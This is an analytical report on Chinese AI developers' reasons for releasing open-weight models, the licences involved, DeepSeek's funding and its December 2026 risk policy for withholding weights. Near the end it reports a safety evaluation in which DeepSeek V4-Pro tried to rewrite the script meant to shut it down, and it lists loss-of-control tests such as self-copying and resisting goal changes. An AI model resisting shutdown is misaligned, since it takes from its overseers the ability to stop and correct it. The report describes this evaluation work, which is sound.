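# Why Chinese AI Leaders Say They Release Their Models Openly, and Whether Those Reasons Bind Them

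## What is released, who speaks for the companies, and what would count as a commitment

Since 2023, several Chinese companies have let anyone download the AI models they build. The leading American developers mostly sell access to their strongest models instead of releasing them. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), found more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing powerful models for download. It also reported that Chinese models made up 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American models. The heads of these Chinese companies have explained the practice many times to journalists, shareholders and prospective investors. Some of their statements describe a past decision and others sound like promises, and listeners have often confused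 the two.

### Weights, and why nobody can take them back

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and alter it by training it further. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them for download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people use the model through a chat application or an API, a paid connection through which their software sends requests to the provider's computers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models released with their weights, training data and code and no restrictions. It lists DeepSeek's R1 among the open-weight models, two levels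 below fully open.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after publishing it. Hugging Face can delete its copy, and Bengio and colleagues accept that this stops many casual users, but nobody can delete the copies on private disks or on other sites. The developer also cannot repair a fault for every user at once, as the provider of a closed model can, and can only post a corrected version and hope that people switch. Users can also remove safeguards more easily than they could from a closed model. An earlier update by much the same group (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, in *International AI Safety Report 2025*) cites experiments in which retraining on fewer than 100 examples undid attempts to make a model "unlearn" dangerous material. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists testing for worst-case misuse, including deliberate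 retraining for harm, as work to do before a release.

All of that concerns a model already published. The next model is a new set of weights that exists only on the developer's machines until the developer uploads it, so a company that has published ten models can withhold the eleventh. Its users would keep the models they already have, but they have no claim on later ones. They depend on what the company's leaders say about future releases and on whatever would make those leaders keep to it.

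A company can also take a middle position by publishing small models and withholding its flagship, the most capable model it offers at the time. It can still truthfully say "We release our models" after stopping the release that most people cared about. Withholding the flagship matters most when it is near the frontier, the capability level of the strongest models available anywhere at a given time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported estimates that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. Five months later, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, a Chinese model called Kimi K3 beat every rival on one leaderboard for frontend coding, which means programming the parts of a website that visitors see. A Chinese company could now realistically have a model as good as anyone's.

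### What "open source" means here, and what the licences allow

Company leaders usually call all this "open source". The term is stricter in ordinary software, where the developer publishes the source code so that others can study, change and rebuild the program. The Open Source Initiative applies the idea to AI in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, which requires developers to release the code that prepared the data, the code that trained the model, the resulting weights, and all the training data they can legally share, with a detailed description of the rest. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, the research models Pythia and OLMo passed. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not, although anyone can download their weights.

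By that standard the Chinese flagships fall short as well. Meinhardt and colleagues list four leading families as having open weights, architecture and code, but no open training data. They add that few developers anywhere share their data and training code. Outsiders can therefore run and modify these models, but cannot rebuild them from scratch or check what data went into them. This matters for commitments because, if a company stops publishing, its users keep a working model that slowly goes out of date, without what they would need to make a successor.

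The licence sets the legal terms on which others may use the downloaded weights. Two permissive licences, both borrowed from software, come up repeatedly. SPDX's *MIT License*, the shorter of the two, lets anyone use, copy, modify, redistribute and sell the material free of charge, provided that the copyright notice stays attached, and it disclaims all warranties. SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* (2004) grants similar freedoms, but it expressly makes the copyright licence perpetual and irrevocable and requires people to mark the files they change. It also licenses the contributors' relevant patents, though a user loses that patent licence by suing someone for patent infringement over the same work. Under either licence, a rival cloud company may sell access to the model without paying the developer.

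Neither licence contains any term about later versions. Each covers only the model released under it, so a developer can license one model irrevocably and keep the next completely secret. A developer can also change the terms between models. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Alibaba put restrictive terms on two sizes of its Qwen2.5 model in 2024, then chose the looser Apache 2.0 for Qwen3 in 2025. Nothing in either licence would prevent a developer from adopting stricter terms for its next model.

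### The five companies and their speakers

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, drew worldwide attention when it released R1 in January 2025. Liang Wenfeng founded both firms and is DeepSeek's chief executive. He rarely speaks in public, so a handful of texts make up most of the record of his public statements.

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, develops the Qwen models. *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission (Luong, 2026), reports that by March 2026 Qwen had the largest family of derivatives on Hugging Face, with more than 100,000. Four people have spoken for Alibaba's policy: the chairman, Joe Tsai; the chief executive, Eddie Wu; Zhou Jingren, a senior technical executive in the cloud business; and Lin Junyang, who became known as the technical lead of the Qwen team.

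Baidu runs China's best-known search engine and makes the ERNIE models. Its co-founder and chief executive, Robin Li, was for some time one of the country's most prominent defenders of closed models.

Moonshot AI, a younger start-up, makes the Kimi models, including K3. Its founder and chief executive is Yang Zhilin. *Who is Zhilin Yang?* (Combs, 2026) profiled him in the week of K3's release.

Zhipu, also called Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models and is listed in Hong Kong. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, and its founder, Tang Jie, speak for the company. Tang, a computer scientist, once taught Yang, according to the Hindustan Times in *The Brains Who Powered China's Surprising AI Leap* (2026).

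### How far to trust each kind of statement

These people's statements reached the public by very different routes. The routes appear below from most to least reliable, judged by how sure a reader can be that the speaker used those words and would be held accountable for them.

Earnings calls and regulatory filings come first. Alibaba and Baidu have shares listed in New York and Hong Kong, and a listed company that misleads its investors risks lawsuits and penalties. That risk attaches mainly to statements of fact, such as last quarter's cloud revenue. In the United States, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 shields many forecasts that come with adequate warnings, so a chief executive who says the company expects to keep releasing models would probably not be in legal trouble if it later stopped. DeepSeek and Moonshot were private in mid-2026 and held no public earnings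 calls, so this kind of evidence is missing for them.

Published interviews come next. The speakers are named and know that others will quote them. But editors may have cut the text, and English readers usually depend on a translator. Mandarin verbs do not change form for tense, so a translator may have to choose between "we open-source our models" and "we will open-source our models", and could make a description of current practice read as a promise.

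Staff posts on social media rank lower. An engineer may know the release schedule better than the chairman, but cannot bind the company and may leave.

Leaked transcripts are weaker still, because they may not match what was said. The main example is a record of Liang's nearly four-hour meeting with potential investors in May 2026. It spread on Chinese social media in July. Feng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that DeepSeek did not officially confirm that the document was authentic.

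Anonymous sources come last because readers cannot judge who is talking or why, but they can still help check other evidence. A month before the leak, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) quoted an unnamed source on an online meeting with investors in May. The source said Liang repeatedly stressed his aim of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities. This was very likely the meeting in the leaked transcript. The match makes it more credible that the transcript records a real event, but it is much weaker evidence that any particular sentence in it about open models is accurate.

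More candid statements can also be less reliable. Liang may have been franker with investors in private than he would be with a reporter, but he was also asking them for money. Anyone can check whether a company's weights are on Hugging Face and under which licence, so where its statements and uploads disagree, the uploads are better evidence of its policy.

### Four questions for every statement

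A speaker may be explaining a past release, forecasting, or promising future releases. "We opened our last model to attract good engineers" is an explanation, and it would remain true if the company never published another model. "Open models will win" is a forecast, which can turn out wrong but can't be broken. A speaker makes a commitment by saying that they will release future models. Many statements are hard to classify because they use a general present tense. "We are an open-source company", for example, can describe a record or announce a policy.

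A company's promise to release its models openly may carry stated conditions, such as "for now" or "where appropriate", and unstated ones, such as which model, how soon after launch and under what licence. Every Chinese developer also depends on the government's permission, so even an unconditional promise from Liang or Yang holds only while Beijing allows it. Tech Policy Press, in *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, points out that the government could stop companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means, and infers that officials did not regard the releases so far as an unacceptable risk. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues saw no sign of a change in the government's position, but thought that a serious AI-related accident or a threat to national security could bring one quickly.

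*What would the speaker lose by reversing it?* The licences impose no penalty, but developers who built on the earlier models may move to a competitor, and researchers who joined in order to publish may leave. Jiang reports that Liang secured his control of DeepSeek by putting in about 20 billion yuan of the roughly 50 billion it raised in its first outside funding round. Outside investors would therefore find it hard to make him either close his models or keep them open.

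Some reasons for releasing models openly apply mainly while a company is behind the leaders. Meinhardt and colleagues report that researchers at these laboratories see open release as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community. That is a good reason for a little-known company, but a much weaker one for a company with the best model in the world, which already has the credibility and would be giving up its lead to competitors. A speaker can hold such a reason sincerely and drop it, without inconsistency, once the company has caught up.

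To see how the questions work together, suppose the chief executive of a listed company tells a newspaper, "We open-source our models because developers everywhere help us improve them, and we will continue as long as it benefits the ecosystem."

The first half of the statement is an explanation. The second half is a promise with a condition that only the speaker can judge, since nobody outside the company can show that a release has stopped benefiting "the ecosystem". "Our models" need not include the flagship, so the company could keep its best model closed, publish three small ones and still be telling the truth. "Open-source" doesn't specify the licence. A reversal would annoy developers and perhaps embarrass the speaker, but a lawsuit over a remark this vague would be hard to win. The stated reason, outside help, would weaken but not disappear if the company reached the frontier, because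 the help would still be useful but competitors would now have something to learn from the weights. The promise is therefore more likely to hold for small models than for the flagship.

By contrast, a second invented sentence might read: "Until the end of 2028 we will publish the weights of every flagship within three months of its launch, under Apache 2.0." Most users probably could not enforce that one in court either, but it specifies the models, the deadline and the licence, so anyone could check whether the company had kept its word.

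## DeepSeek: Liang Wenfeng's reasons in 2024 and 2026

Liang gave his fullest reasons for publishing DeepSeek's models in two long conversations, and those reasons changed less between the two than his company did. The first was a July 2024 interview with Waves, a publication of the Chinese business-news company 36Kr, when his hedge fund was funding DeepSeek and the company had given little thought to revenue. The second was the leaked investor meeting of May 2026, during DeepSeek's first outside funding round.

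### The 2024 interview

Shortly before the Waves interview, DeepSeek had released V2, a model that cost about one yuan to run per million tokens, the word fragments providers use to measure usage. It was cheap partly because of a new design called multi-head latent attention, which cuts the memory needed by one part of a running model to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. DeepSeek had also published the design. In the interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates in full, the interviewer asked Liang where a company would find a lasting advantage if everyone could copy its inventions.

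Liang replied that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when technology is changing this fast, and that OpenAI's closed models had not stopped others from catching up. But a temporary lead can still be worth a lot of money. Liang came close to conceding this later in the interview, when he said that Nvidia's chips contain no secrets in theory, but catching up takes so long that the company's moat is wide in practice.

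Liang said DeepSeek's moat is its staff, who learn to innovate by doing it and carry the know-how to the next project. A competitor who downloads V2 doesn't gain the ability to build its successor. This is plausible, especially as DeepSeek does not publish its training data. But the staff would also keep their know-how if DeepSeek closed its models, so the argument explains why publishing is safe without giving a reason to do it.

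Liang gave a cultural reason for releasing models openly, calling open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He said that researchers enjoy seeing others follow their work, and that a company that contributes earns respect and attracts people. This gives DeepSeek a real motive to keep publishing, since people who joined partly for that reason would notice at once if it stopped. Openness was not the only attraction, though. When Waves asked how such a little-known company could recruit the best people, Liang credited the difficulty of its problems, which a closed laboratory can also offer.

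He also said that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing. That was easier to say in 2024 than it would be later, because DeepSeek was hardly trying to sell its model and so lost little when others sold it. Waves described it as the only one of China's seven large-model start-ups with no consumer products and no full plan for making money.

The interviewer then asked whether DeepSeek would close its models later, as OpenAI and Mistral had. "We will not change to closed source," Liang answered, adding that having a strong technical ecosystem first was more important. This is the closest he has come to a commitment, and he did not qualify it with "for now". But he named no model, deadline or licence, and the verb 会 in his original answer, 我们不会闭源, can express either a firm intention or only an expectation, like the English "will".

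The word "first" also matters, because a reader could take Liang to mean that DeepSeek would stay open until the ecosystem existed. Later retellings omit the word. Kong (孔, 2026), in *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑*, quotes him as ranking the ecosystem above a closed business model, without mentioning which would come first. ChinaTalk, introducing the translation, wrote that DeepSeek had committed to open-sourcing all of its models, but Liang had not said "all".

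Waves then asked about money, and Liang said DeepSeek had no financing plans "in the short term". Because he put a time limit on this answer, the lack of one in his previous answer looks more deliberate. Waves had also interviewed him in 2023. Its 2024 article repeats a slogan from that interview about being insanely ambitious and insanely sincere, but nothing from it about open or closed models.

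### What DeepSeek released

For the next two years DeepSeek did what Liang had said. It released V3 and then R1, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* (August 2026) reported that it had released every model since R1 openly under the MIT licence. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (December 2026) described MIT as the main licence for DeepSeek's weights, so there may be exceptions.

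DeepSeek released the full version of V4-Pro on 13 August 2026, according to *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* (TMTPost, 钛媒体). On the same day it published Harness, the software that lets its models carry out long tasks as agents. Huang (黄, 2026) reports in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* that DeepSeek ranked V4 among the leading open models in reasoning and coding, but that V4, unlike R1, did not narrow the gap with the most advanced American models.

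DeepSeek's record is good, and it is stronger evidence than anything Liang said. But it covers only models that trailed the best closed ones, so DeepSeek has not yet had to decide whether to openly release a model that nobody else can match.

### How reliable the 2026 transcript is

The Chinese business-news site Huxiu (虎嗅) published a long version of the leaked transcript, *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), with a warning at the top. The text came from a PDF dated 20 May that was circulating online. Speech-recognition software had produced the text and an AI system had tidied it, without marking who was speaking. Huxiu had no recording to check it against, and neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it.

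The errors are easy to find. In one passage Liang compares "not open-sourcing" (不开源) to his other acts of self-restraint and calls it a concession by DeepSeek. The sentence makes sense only without 不, the character for "not". In an English version of the question session published by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, an investor asks about coding agents reaching "the MILES/office level". The investor most likely said Mythos and Opus, two Anthropic models. A similar mistake in a sentence about future releases might go unnoticed if the sentence still made sense.

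Liu (刘, 2026), in *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*, summarised a copy of more than 34,000 characters for the financial outlet Yicai. Liang's reported reaction to the leak is a further sign that the meeting took place. ChinaTalk relays reports that he was so angry that he paused a new funding round and postponed a stock-market listing. Huang's chronology also has the round stopping in July and resuming in August. It would be strange for Liang to react this way to a forgery, though a funding round can pause for many reasons.

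The reports are more reliable for Liang's arguments than for his exact words, because he repeated the arguments throughout the meeting and several outlets summarise them the same way.

### Restraint as a strategy

Liang began with the company's vision. He told the investors that DeepSeek has no performance targets and hardly any formal organisation, and that a shared wish to do something useful for humanity holds it together. He said this vision requires open source, whereas Zhipu's openness struck him as forced. He gave the example of a new model that DeepSeek had priced high because it feared too much demand. The team was unhappy, and when he cut the price to a quarter, people cheered in the company chat.

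Liang says nobody has ever written the vision down and each employee may understand it a little differently. Outsiders therefore cannot hold DeepSeek to it, but its staff can. Liang has reason to listen to them because he called the stability of his team the one interest he could not compromise on. This protects openness as long as the staff care more about it than about what closed models might earn them. The funding round gave employees stock options, which are worth more if the company makes more money, so they now have somewhat more reason to favor closed models.

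His commercial argument starts from the size of the market. An ordinary software company might have a market of a few billion dollars a year, and opening its product could reduce that to a few hundred million or less. AI, he suggested, might eventually account for a tenth of GDP. World output is above $100 trillion a year, so that would be more than $10 trillion. No company could keep that much to itself because others would find ways to stop it, so a company that wants to survive needs some mechanism that limits its own gains.

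It is plausible that no company will capture a tenth of the world economy, but that does not by itself justify open weights. A company can also leave money to others by charging low prices or letting customers build the applications, and Liang says DeepSeek does both. He would need a further reason why sharing has to include the model itself.

Liang argued that restraint makes success more likely, and Feng notes how often the word "restraint" came up during the meeting. Liang said he had no doubt that AGI would be enormously valuable, and that he would rather raise DeepSeek's chance of building it than its share of the proceeds. In simple terms, the expected gain is the chance of success multiplied by the share kept and the size of the prize. Giving up half the share increases the expected gain if it more than doubles the chance of success. A company that starts with a 10% chance could plausibly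 manage that, but one that starts at 60% could not, because doubling its chance would take it past 100%.

Liang said that publishing a model raises the odds because the staff take pride in it and work together better, and because the public and other companies welcome it, so DeepSeek meets less resistance. He thought events had proved him right, since a group of ordinary people with little money, few chips and no reputation had succeeded, and he saw no explanation other than restraint.

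That history leaves out High-Flyer. The Waves article of 2024 described DeepSeek as the only company outside the technology giants with 10,000 A100s, then a leading Nvidia chip for AI, and Liang told the same interviewer that money had never been a problem. DeepSeek may have had far fewer resources than its American competitors, but it had many more than an ordinary start-up. In any case, one company's success could not show that restraint was the cause.

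Gao Xi, a DeepSeek engineer, has since made part of the argument in public, telling a conference in Wuzhen in November 2026 that the opponent in AI is time rather than other developers. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* (2026) reports his view that a laboratory should publish a better method as soon as it finds one, because everyone will benefit from AGI whoever builds it. Gao was talking about methods and software, and he cannot commit the company to releasing its weights. Still, his remarks show that Liang was not simply inventing an attractive philosophy for investors.

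Liang also argued that DeepSeek would gain little by closing its models, since doing so would not win it the market. In The Low Down's translation, he expects three or four Chinese model companies to remain in real competition, separated only by time and cost, with no windfall profits for any of them. This extends his 2024 argument about temporary advantages to profits.

The prices investors pay suggest that many of them disagree. Kong reported in October 2026 that Anthropic, which does not release its models' weights, was expected to list at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. DeepSeek's valuation at the time was around 500 billion yuan, or somewhat over $70 billion. Anthropic also has stronger models and far more revenue, so the gap does not show how much value a company gains by keeping its weights closed. But the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody will earn exceptional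 profits from a leading closed model.

DeepSeek's low running costs give its income some protection even if anyone may download its models. According to Liu, Liang told the investors that running a large open model takes considerable skill, and that running it as cheaply as DeepSeek does takes more. He guessed that Alibaba's or Tencent's costs were several times higher. If so, DeepSeek could undercut everyone else selling the same model, and customers would keep buying from it.

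Five months later, on 20 October, DeepSeek gave away some of that advantage by publishing DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models to large numbers of users. It said it wanted to help others lower their costs. If DeepSeek believed that its low serving costs made openness affordable, it had good reason to keep DeepInfer private. Liang may believe, as he did in 2024, that his team will stay ahead anyway, or he may care less about the safeguard than he implied in his pitch to investors. Either way, the release is better evidence of his sincerity than the transcript.

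Safety hardly figured in Liang's reasons. ChinaTalk found no discussion of the dangers of AGI in the leaked minutes. However, TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that by December DeepSeek had adopted a risk policy with such conditions.

### "May", "very probably" and "will"

The most important sentence in the transcript is about whether DeepSeek will open its strongest future model, and sources word it differently. In the text published by the Chinese news outlet Blue Whale, Liang says that the strongest model "may" also be opened. Liu's article for Yicai uses 大概率, which means "very probably". Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) rendered Liu's version as "likely", and a newspaper that carried the Reuters story used "may" beneath the headline. The summary at the top of Huxiu's page says without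 any hedge that DeepSeek's strongest future models will also be open.

Readers could reasonably conclude from Huxiu's summary alone that Liang had promised to publish every future flagship, or from Blue Whale's text alone that he had only declined to rule it out.

The hedged versions are more likely to be right, because people who summarise a long text often drop a "probably" to save space and seldom add one. Liu's article is also a paraphrase, so the exact strength of the hedge is uncertain. With "may" or "very probably" in it, the sentence is a forecast about a decision that is largely Liang's own, and he could withhold the next flagship without breaking his word.

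In 2024 Liang said without qualification that DeepSeek would not go closed, but that wording would still let it withhold a flagship. His 2026 statement is more informative because it addresses the strongest model in particular, but it is also weaker because he apparently left himself some room. Anyone who quotes the 2024 sentence as a promise about flagships is combining its firmness with the subject of the 2026 statement.

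### The ten-month arithmetic

Liang argued that openness does not conflict with paid use, telling the investors that DeepSeek could make about six times its costs while its weights were free to download. Elsewhere in the transcript, he says the company sets its prices to earn back the cost of its equipment in ten months, though its accounts spread that cost over three or five years.

Suppose DeepSeek buys servers for 60 million yuan. To recover the money in ten months, it must earn 6 million yuan a month from them after running costs. Spread over five years, the purchase price comes to 1 million yuan a month, so income is six times cost. Spread over three years, it comes to about 1.67 million a month, and the ratio falls to 3.6. The "six times" figure evidently assumes five years. It also includes the money that repays the purchase. Over five years the servers would bring in 360 million yuan,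 of which 300 million, or five times the purchase price, would be profit.

The calculation assumes that income holds steady for five years, which is optimistic in a business where prices keep falling. If income halved every year, the servers would still be profitable, but much less so. They would bring in 72 million yuan in the first year and about 140 million over all five, or 2.3 times their cost.

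By the same calculation, a competitor that needs three times as much equipment to serve the same model at the same price would get its money back in thirty months, and so make a profit even over three years. With four times the equipment, it would need forty months, losing money over three years but making some over five. According to Huxiu's summary, other companies cannot profitably host the model at DeepSeek's price. For that to be true, their costs would have to be at least 3.6 times DeepSeek's on the three-year basis, or six times on the five-year basis. Liang's "several times" might be just large enough.

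Someone at the meeting objected in the chat that a ten-month payback was too profitable. Liang agreed that there was room to cut prices but said a lower price would not bring in many more users, because everyone could already afford the model. By the same reasoning, he could have doubled the price and nearly doubled his revenue, and he cited his decision not to as another example of restraint.

But his idea of a reasonable profit has grown. In 2024 he told Waves that V2's price left only a small margin above cost. In February 2025 DeepSeek published an analysis of R1 that put a day's revenue at $562,027 and the profit at 545% of costs, which implies costs of about $87,000. The revenue was theoretical, since it assumed customers paid the full R1 price for all use. That revenue is nearly six and a half times cost, close to the figure in the transcript. DeepSeek's costs had fallen as its engineers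 improved the software, and the company kept some of the savings.

DeepSeek may since have begun recovering its money much faster than the ten-month standard Liang had given investors. According to Kong, when DeepSeek published DeepInfer, it put its income at $38 per chip per hour at off-peak rates. A chip earning that rate around the clock would take in about $27,000 in thirty days and more than $270,000 in ten months, several times what an AI chip normally costs. The $38 may, however, describe a fully loaded system rather than an average hour.

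None of this includes research, where most of the money goes. Huang cites The Information's figures for the first seven months of 2026: revenue of about 475 million yuan, a net loss of about 715 million, and roughly 11 billion spent on AI infrastructure. Revenue averaged 68 million yuan a month. With a ten-month payback, equipment costing 680 million yuan would bring in that much, and 680 million is about 6% of the infrastructure spending. The rest presumably went on research, free users and future capacity, though some of the 11 billion was rent and some of the equipment may have arrived too late to earn anything.

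Liang's figure shows that DeepSeek can sell access to a model at a large profit even though the weights are free, but not that those profits can pay for the next model. According to Huxiu's summary, he estimated that $1 billion of annualised revenue would cover all of DeepSeek's expenses, including research. Kong reports that DeepSeek reached that level in the autumn. By then it was spending on infrastructure at an annual rate of nearly $2.8 billion and making up the difference with investors' money.

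### Outside money as a test of his word

Liang spent three years turning investors away. He had told Waves that more investment does not mean more innovation, and PEdaily (投资界) reports in *就等梁文锋敲钟了* (2026) that he refused because outsiders would interfere with strategy and push the company to make money and list too early. DeepSeek opened its first outside funding round in April 2026 and closed it in June at about 51 billion yuan. Liang was the largest contributor, followed by Tencent with 10 billion and the battery maker CATL and its affiliates with 5 billion.

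A second round followed within months. DeepSeek sought 50 billion yuan and raised 105.5 billion, according to TMTPost, with Tencent and the CATL group contributing 10 billion each. New investors included the chipmakers SMIC and ChangXin Memory, the phone maker Vivo and the carmaker Geely. The Wall Street Journal put the round at $15 billion, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

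DeepSeek hired the investment bank CITIC Securities in September to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market for technology companies, according to a Reuters story summarised in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). Kong reports that the company planned to file its prospectus by the end of 2026 and start trading in 2027. In the leaked transcript, Liang says that he and his colleagues founded DeepSeek with no thought of going public.

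Liang had said only that he had no plans to raise money in the short term, and nearly two years passed before he changed course, so he did not break a promise. But his reason, that money was not DeepSeek's problem, no longer held by 2026, partly because of the staff. JRJ (金融界), in *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026), explains that employees held options with no outside price, while shares in the listed competitor Zhipu had risen more than twentyfold. Luo Fuli, a main contributor to V3, left for Xiaomi, and Guo Daya, a core researcher on R1, went to ByteDance.

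Those departures also show that open source was not enough to keep at least some of the people Liang most wanted to keep. In 2024 he said that publishing research and working on hard problems would attract talented people. DeepSeek was still doing both when Luo and Guo left, and competitors won them over with very large pay packages. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek loses fewer people than its competitors do, which may be true, but he also said the risk to the team had fallen a lot since employees received options in the round.

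Liang could be defended on the grounds that he took the money without giving up what he had been protecting. Apart from the state's AI fund, which invested directly, the outside investors in the first round had to put their money into partnerships that he manages. They have no votes and cannot sell for five years. In return, they get early access to financial information and a preferential right to invest in later rounds. PEdaily argues that by raising money Liang was acknowledging that competition now required it, not changing his principles.

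Liang was also selective about investors. Liu reports that DeepSeek invited only a few institutions and looked for partners whose long-term interests matched its own. One Chinese investor who took part in the negotiations told Liu that his firm withdrew because DeepSeek would not say enough about how it would make money or how investors could eventually sell their stakes. Investors who need clear answers to those questions would probably also press for closed models later, so the process may have screened out some of that pressure.

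Choosing investors carefully gets harder as their number grows. Huang describes firms reselling parts of their places in the first round through chains of intermediate companies, some charging upfront fees of 6% to 15%. One Hong Kong family office received offers through eight channels. Liang has started vetting some of the final investors himself. Outsiders' share of the company has also grown, from nearly 8% after the first round to close to a quarter now, if outsiders supplied the whole second round at the reported valuation of about 500 billion yuan before the new money.

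Some of what Liang feared from investors has happened anyway, even though they have no votes to force it. DeepSeek raised its overall prices in August 2026 and began charging different rates for peak and off-peak hours. From November it also charged for web searches made through its API. These changes show that the need for revenue can alter the company's conduct while Liang remains fully in control. The price rise does not prove that he had abandoned restraint, because chips had become more expensive to rent.

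An investor at the May meeting asked Liang how he would balance pure research against the demands of public shareholders. Liang said he wanted both, and that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could put all its effort into selling access to its models, which would be enough to support a listed company. But giving away the weights would hurt DeepSeek most in that situation, because competitors would have time to learn to run its model cheaply and DeepSeek would have no better one to sell.

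DeepSeek's funding history suggests how its policy on open models might change. Liang refused investors because he wanted independence, then dropped his refusal when he found terms that gave him both independence and money. Much of his case for open weights likewise rests on what they achieve: a proud and stable team, goodwill from outside, and better odds of reaching AGI. If stock options kept the team together and publishing papers and software earned enough goodwill, he could withhold a flagship model and still believe he was following the same vision. Investors in a listed DeepSeek would want to know how likely that is, and the prospectus would be the first document in which the company was legally liable for what it told them about it.

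## DeepSeek: the December 2026 rules for withholding weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a twelve-page "AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary" on its website, setting out for the first time when it would withhold a model's weights. The policy made safety an official ground for withholding a model, though Liang had hardly mentioned safety when he explained his reasons for openness.

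The document was online only briefly. Guancha (观察者网), in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), reported on 4 December that DeepSeek had taken it down, working from copies saved by social-media users. Guancha did not explain why. The removal does not show that DeepSeek has dropped the policy, since companies sometimes take a file down to correct it. By then several outlets had summarised the text, and their accounts agree on the main points.

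DeepSeek describes the policy as an internal framework for managing its models' systemic risks, according to National Business Daily's (每日经济新闻) *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). The European Union's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", and the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI covers nearly the same four areas as DeepSeek's policy. DeepSeek may therefore have written the policy partly for European regulators.

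### The reasons for openness

DeepSeek begins by reaffirming that it will keep releasing open weights. According to Cheng (程, 2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, its reasons are that open weights speed up academic research, drive economic innovation, make models more transparent by letting outsiders inspect how they behave, and let organisations keep their data on their own machines by running the model there.

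The last reason DeepSeek gives is that people can adapt an open model to defend themselves, which makes society less dependent on any single provider. For example, a bank's security team could train a downloaded model to look for weaknesses in the bank's own software, and could keep using it if a closed provider failed or cut the bank off. Attackers could use the same skill to look for weaknesses in other people's software, so the argument needs to address whether defenders or attackers gain more.

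Liang's reasons were mostly benefits to DeepSeek: a proud team, goodwill and better odds of reaching AGI. The reasons in the policy are benefits to other people. They don't depend on DeepSeek being behind its competitors, but they give the company less of a selfish motive to keep releasing its weights.

### Separate approvals for the website and for download

ChinaTechNews reports that a DeepSeek model now needs separate approvals for hosted use and for download. A hosted model runs behind filters on DeepSeek's servers, which can block a dangerous request or answer, but those filters do not come with the weights. DeepSeek will therefore switch the filters off when it tests every model it plans to release openly.

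A recent test of V4-Pro suggests how much the filters can matter. DeepSeek commissioned the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published about a week before the policy, from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation that designed and ran the tests. Concordia says that DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings and that its own fee did not depend on them. In one test, the model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down. According to ChinaTechNews, it did so 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

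Anyone who runs the downloaded weights without adding their own filters gets something closer to the 40% model. Still, this was a controlled test, and it is better evidence of how the model tends to behave than of whether it could escape control. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes the model as safer than its previous version but still fragile when people try to get around its protections, particularly in cybersecurity. DeepSeek released this version in August, more than three months before Concordia's results appeared, so the results could not have affected that decision. The new policy requires the test without filters to take place before release.

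### Four areas and three tiers

DeepSeek tests its models in four areas:

- **Cyberattack:** whether the model could carry out attacks on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological harm:** whether it makes such weapons easier to design, obtain or use.
- **Manipulation:** whether it could sway large populations, or a few very important decision-makers, by persuasion or deceit.
- **Loss of control:** whether people might become unable to steer, change or shut down the model. Zhao (赵, 2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, reports that this includes copying itself, improving itself, seeking power and resisting changes to its goals.

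In each area, the testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. For example, DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to (Liu 刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

For each area, DeepSeek then puts the model in one of three tiers. It compares the model with the strongest one that anyone can download and with the frontier, which here means the world's leading models available only through controlled services.

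A model is L1 in an area if it is weaker there than the strongest open model. DeepSeek may publish an L1 model after the ordinary safety assessment.

A model is L2 if it matches or beats the strongest open model but falls short of the frontier. DeepSeek must then do a "red-line analysis", which examines how close the model comes to making some unacceptable harm possible. Guancha reports that the red lines draw on a framework published by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The five kinds of red line each depend on where the model runs, who might misuse it and what it would let them do. Cheng adds three conditions for release. DeepSeek must apply its safeguards strictly, giving priority to those that still work after people have downloaded the model. It must finish the tests without filters and consider releasing the model in stages. Its ethics committee must also explicitly approve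 the release.

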